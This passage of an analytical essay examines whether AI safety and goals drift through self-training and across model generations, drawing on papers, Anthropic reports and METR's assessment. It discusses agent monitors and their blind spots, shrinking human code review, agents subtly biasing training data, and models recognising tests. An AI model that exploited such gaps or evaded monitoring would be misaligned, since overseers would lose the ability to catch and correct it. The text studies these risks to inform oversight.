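Shao and colleagues tried several ways to repair the damage, but these only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. An instruction to consider safety when selecting an answer raised the workflow's refusal rate from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent. Each instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level.

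Although these repairs failed, the changes can still be reversed. In the memory experiment, the weights stayed the same, so deleting the saved strategies would restore the original agent, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Developers can also undo self-training if they keep a copy of the earlier weights. To do so, they need a way to notice that something has gone wrong and a reason to give up the gains.

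Mao and colleagues checked each saved procedure when the agent wrote it and again before the agent reused it. The checker could delete or narrow the unsafe parts of a procedure but could not add anything. In tests on one of the agents, these checks cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent of tasks. If the remaining failures were independent, an agent would still have an even chance of causing harm at least once in 17 such tasks.

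Liu and colleagues used the original model as a fixed reference. They identified the internal features that cause the model to refuse harmful requests and recorded how active these features were before self-training. These features make up less than 2 per cent of the total. During training, a penalty discouraged departures from the recorded activity. If the average departure at the end is at most ε, the probability of refusal on their set of harmful requests has changed by at most C√ε, where the constant C depends on the model. The number of steps does not appear in this limit.

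The guarantee holds only if training keeps the departure below ε. Because of the square root, halving the permitted change in refusals requires a departure four times smaller. Liu and colleagues report that the method preserved refusals better than a reward for safe answers did, and reduced ability only slightly. But it protects a behaviour they already knew how to find. To protect a goal this way, developers would first have to identify the features that represent it.

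### SAHOO's attempt to measure drift

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) describe a system meant to detect and stop drift between cycles of improvement. They ran it with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, 63 each in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. In each cycle, the model answers a task, the system scores the answer, and the model is prompted for a better one. A task could run for up to 20 cycles.

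The model's weights do not change in SAHOO, although the paper calls the process recursive self-improvement. In its formulation, the "improved model" in each cycle is the same model with a new prompt. Gong and colleagues classify revision within a single task as local improvement, which they distinguish from changes that persist into later work. SAHOO's results therefore apply to repeated editing and provide little evidence about a series of successors.

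To measure drift, the system compares each answer with the model's first answer to the same task. Its Goal Drift Index is

The weighted sum is 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary.

Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and the alarm level of 0.44 to human judgements of drift, using only 54 observations. The first answer is a sound reference, but the index measures changes in text, which are a poor guide to changes in goals. Suppose the model writes a program for the heating system, and a revision makes it read the temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. This might change only a word or two, so the index would barely rise. If a revision doubled the program's length by adding comments, the index would rise though the program did the same thing. The index also counts replacing a wrong answer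 with a right one as drift.

The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three subjects. It rose in the early cycles and levelled off by the third to fifth. Answer quality improved by 18.3 per cent in programming, 16.8 per cent in mathematics and 3.8 per cent in truthfulness. The programming and mathematics answers never broke the researchers' rules, such as a ban on certain software libraries. The truthfulness answers broke the rules 170 times, mostly by making things up. The safeguards therefore seemed to work best where a computer can easily check the rules.

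An average below the alarm level is weak evidence that the system controls drift, because the system halts a task as soon as the index passes that level. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that drift would probably have been much higher without the safeguards, but they did not run the same tasks without them.

Some of the reported figures contradict each other. The paper says in one place that 27.5 per cent of the tasks converged and in another that 91.5 per cent did. Both times it gives the count as 173 out of 189, which matches only the higher figure. It reports 3,780 cycles, or 20 for every task, although most tasks supposedly converged after about eight and should then have stopped. It also attributes 117 relapses into lower quality to a single task, even though no task ran for more than 20 cycles. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the results are not a reliable estimate of how fast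 drift occurs or how well the safeguards limit it.

### From falling refusals to a chance of failure

None of these results gives a value for p. The 18 per cent loss of refusals per round measures a change in behaviour, not the chance of losing the original goal, so it can't be used in the survival formula. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of a model's goals. A model may refuse less because it follows instructions more readily, with its other aims unchanged, or it may keep refusing while pursuing something its developers never intended.

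The series are also short. The longest run of refusal tests covered 500 steps. Even if every step had left the model's goals intact and the steps counted as independent trials, the rule of three would show only that p was below about 0.6 per cent. Keeping them intact over a billion steps would require a p hundreds of millions of times smaller.

In all these experiments, researchers decided in advance how the system would generate changes and which ones it would keep. Some models set their own exercises or wrote their own procedures, but none had to examine a proposed successor and decide whether it would pursue the same goals. The experiments are therefore closest to Yudkowsky's default case of haphazard self-improvement. They are good evidence that safety can decline in present models when nobody acts to protect it, but much weaker evidence about an AI that is trying to keep its goals. Gong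 and colleagues survey systems that rewrite their own code or the procedure by which they improve, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but stress that better performance does not establish that a system has remained safe.

Gong and colleagues propose measuring how risk changes from one version to the next while keeping the judge and test conditions fixed. Otherwise, a stricter judge could make an unchanged system look worse, and a judge that had adapted to the system's output could hide a real decline. To find out whether the updates caused a change, researchers would start two copies from the same state, let one update itself, freeze the other, and give both the same tests. They would also need to distinguish the failure rate from the number of failures, since a system that does more work has more chances to fail.

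The survey suggests that when an AI selects its own changes, researchers compare the proposals it accepts with all those it considered. Suppose an AI considers two equally weighted proposals, one leading to harmful actions in 10 per cent of cases and the other in 30 per cent. The average is 20 per cent, so always accepting the second adds 10 percentage points to the risk. An AI that was good at preserving safe behaviour would usually accept the first. To measure this, researchers would also have to keep and test the versions the AI rejected.

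## What developers report across model generations

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so alignment errors could accumulate from one model to the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about its own series of models. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, gives figures for the share of research that AI performs, how the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

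Anthropic measured AI involvement in its research and development on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close human direction. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

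These shares depend on Claude's own judgement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One Claude model then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and another rated how automated each task was. Kim and colleagues found that a model tends to accept mistakes it would make itself, so two Claude models could agree on a wrong rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the industry's lack of a standard method.

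Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, the process differs from the one in the billion-step argument, where the AI itself decides whether its successor is acceptable and nobody outside can correct a mistake. At Anthropic, people still supervise the work, decide whether to release the result, and can go back to an earlier model if they notice that something is wrong.

### Ten steps or 24 billion

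Anthropic released at least a dozen Claude models in the two years to November 2026, but they belong to several parallel product lines rather than a single chain. The Opus line is easier to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports on pre-release tests, dates from February. The company published the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on 28 May and 24 July, and released Opus 5.5 in late September. That is at least three replacements in under eight months, or about ten in two years at the same pace.

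Counting training runs gives a larger number than counting releases, because some models are never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. At one such run a month, a developer would complete 24 in two years, not counting any smaller experiments.

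The number of steps is much larger if every action by an AI agent counts as one. Around 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month, whereas Yudkowsky had allowed two years for a billion steps. Many of the agents' decisions must be trivial, such as opening a file, and only some lead to a change in the code. The third row of the table is based on a guess that one decision in 1,000 does.

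| What counts as a step | Steps in two years | p that gives a total risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one Opus model with the next | about 10 | 10^-3 |
| Finishing a major training run | about 24 | 4 × 10^-4 |
| A code change by an agent (assumed rate) | 24 million | 4 × 10^-10 |
| Any decision by an agent | 24 billion | 4 × 10^-13 |

The last row is a poor count of self-modifications, although it resembles the situation in the 2013 argument. An agent's decisions do not ordinarily change the weights of the model that makes them, so the billionth decision of the month may come from the same model as the first, with goals no further from the original. An error can reach a later generation only through what the agents produce, such as training data, code and tests. For goals that pass from one model to the next, the relevant number is closer to 10 or 24.

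What a successor inherits also depends on how developers make it. If they continue training the old model, the successor starts with its weights and may keep any fault in its goals. If they start from scratch, a fault can reach the new model only through the training data or through the old model's work on it. Subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated data, worked only between models with the same base, so starting from scratch might prevent it.

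With so few steps, a moderate p no longer makes failure almost certain. If p is 1 per cent per training run, the chance of at least one failure in 24 runs is about 21 per cent, and if p is one in a thousand, it is 2.4 per cent. But 24 runs are too few to detect a p this small. Even if all 24 models had demonstrably kept their goals, the rule of three would show only that p was below about 12 per cent.

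### METR's study of the pace

A faster developer completes more steps in a year or makes each step larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how fast one company is developing AI. METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff members.

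METR's main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). On a simple reading, scores would have grown about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

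The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify. METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. In informal polls, staff estimated that they worked about 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

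METR also learned that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more. This finding supports Anthropic's statement that people remain involved, but it is based partly on what staff told METR.

If a developer doubles its pace of progress but releases models as often as before, each model differs twice as much from the last. This weakens Christiano's case for a few closely monitored steps, which assumes each new version is only slightly more capable than the one checking it. If the developer keeps the steps small, it takes twice as many in a year, which raises the yearly risk. However, METR measured capability and did not estimate how often a successor loses its predecessor's goals.

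Outsiders can check little of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that researchers on both sides remain quite uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

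### What people infer from the acceleration

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that such a rapid arrival would probably kill everyone. thezvi acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet bottlenecks, and also quoted Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

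Two measurements are too few to support such a precise date. The share of research that Claude leads rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months. If it keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it will reach 100 per cent early in 2028, but if it keeps multiplying at the same rate, it will get there in November 2026. A levelling-off would fit the two points equally well. Even if Claude led all the research, people would still supervise it, because "leads" is one level below full autonomy.

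Forecasts made before the study were more cautious. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that the underlying rate had not changed. From the public models alone, one could still argue this, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

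Most of these warnings are about the speed of progress, while the billion-step argument is about the number of steps. McCandlish wrote that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. Anthropic has said that AI's growing role could make increasingly capable systems harder to understand or control. A developer could address both concerns by slowing down, which leaves more time for checks. But slowing down would not help against errors that no check can detect, because those add up with each step, however long it takes.

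### Alignment ratings from one model to the next

Anthropic's alignment ratings have not steadily worsened from one model to the next, as one might expect if errors were accumulating across generations. The ratings also do not measure how far a model is from the original goals.

*Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's judgement that the model was the company's best-aligned so far by a significant margin. Anthropic also judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm when it does misbehave, even if that is rare. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does four times as much damage each time, the risk has doubled even though alignment has improved.

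Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 was also the most capable Sonnet to date, so the rating alone does not show whether the increase reflects accumulating error or only greater capability.

In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports "no new concerning alignment properties" and says the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is mildly reassuring, but "new" means relative to existing models. A series of such comparisons can miss drift, just as a corrector can if it compares each version only with the one before.

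Suppose a developer tests every model in 1,000 conversations, and the first misbehaves in 5 per cent of them. The results of two equally good models will often differ by a percentage point by chance. If the true rate rises by half a point with each generation, nearly every comparison between successive models will look like noise. After ten generations the rate will have doubled to 10 per cent, and a direct comparison between the first and last models would almost certainly reveal the increase. The developer would have to give both models the same tests with the same judge, as Gong and colleagues recommend. The tests would also have to capture how models behave in real use, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a test.

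The finding about Mythos Preview is evidence against steady growth in the faults that Anthropic measures. Developers may have trained away faults they found in earlier generations, or some models may turn out better than others for unrelated reasons. Distinguishing these explanations would require tracking a particular fault through several generations, with a record of what the developers did about it. Neither explanation applies to faults that the tests do not cover.

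Released models are also a selected group. A developer that dislikes a model's test results can retrain it or hold it back, which makes the public series look better than the full series of training runs. The good results are still evidence, because this selection is a form of outside correction. But they are evidence about the AI and its human overseers together, and would not carry over to an AI that chose its own successors.

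In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same evidence can therefore lead to different conclusions depending on the threshold used.

### The checks on AI-written work

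Anthropic runs several correctors on its agents. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks every action on the main internal platform before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 per billion. That rate can't be used as a value for p, because some blocked actions were probably harmless and the rate excludes any harmful actions the monitor missed. Blocked actions are also not much evidence about a successor's goals, because an agent might slightly bias the training data without taking any single action that looked dangerous.

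A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People see about 50 of them, so human judgement depends on the automated ranking. If the ranking and the agents share a blind spot, a serious case could go unread among the rest.

People are also short of time to check code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck in the company's work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026, measured in lines of code a day, was eight times what it had been earlier, though it says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If output rose that much and each engineer could read only as many lines as before, the share of code that people review would fall to an eighth of what it was, and AI would have to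 check the rest or it would go unchecked.

AI already does some of the safety work. In a sample week in July, safety research took about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the share used for AI-driven research. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on people. The figures also don't measure how well this work corrects errors, which depends on the proportion it finds and on whether the errors it misses are the ones that last.
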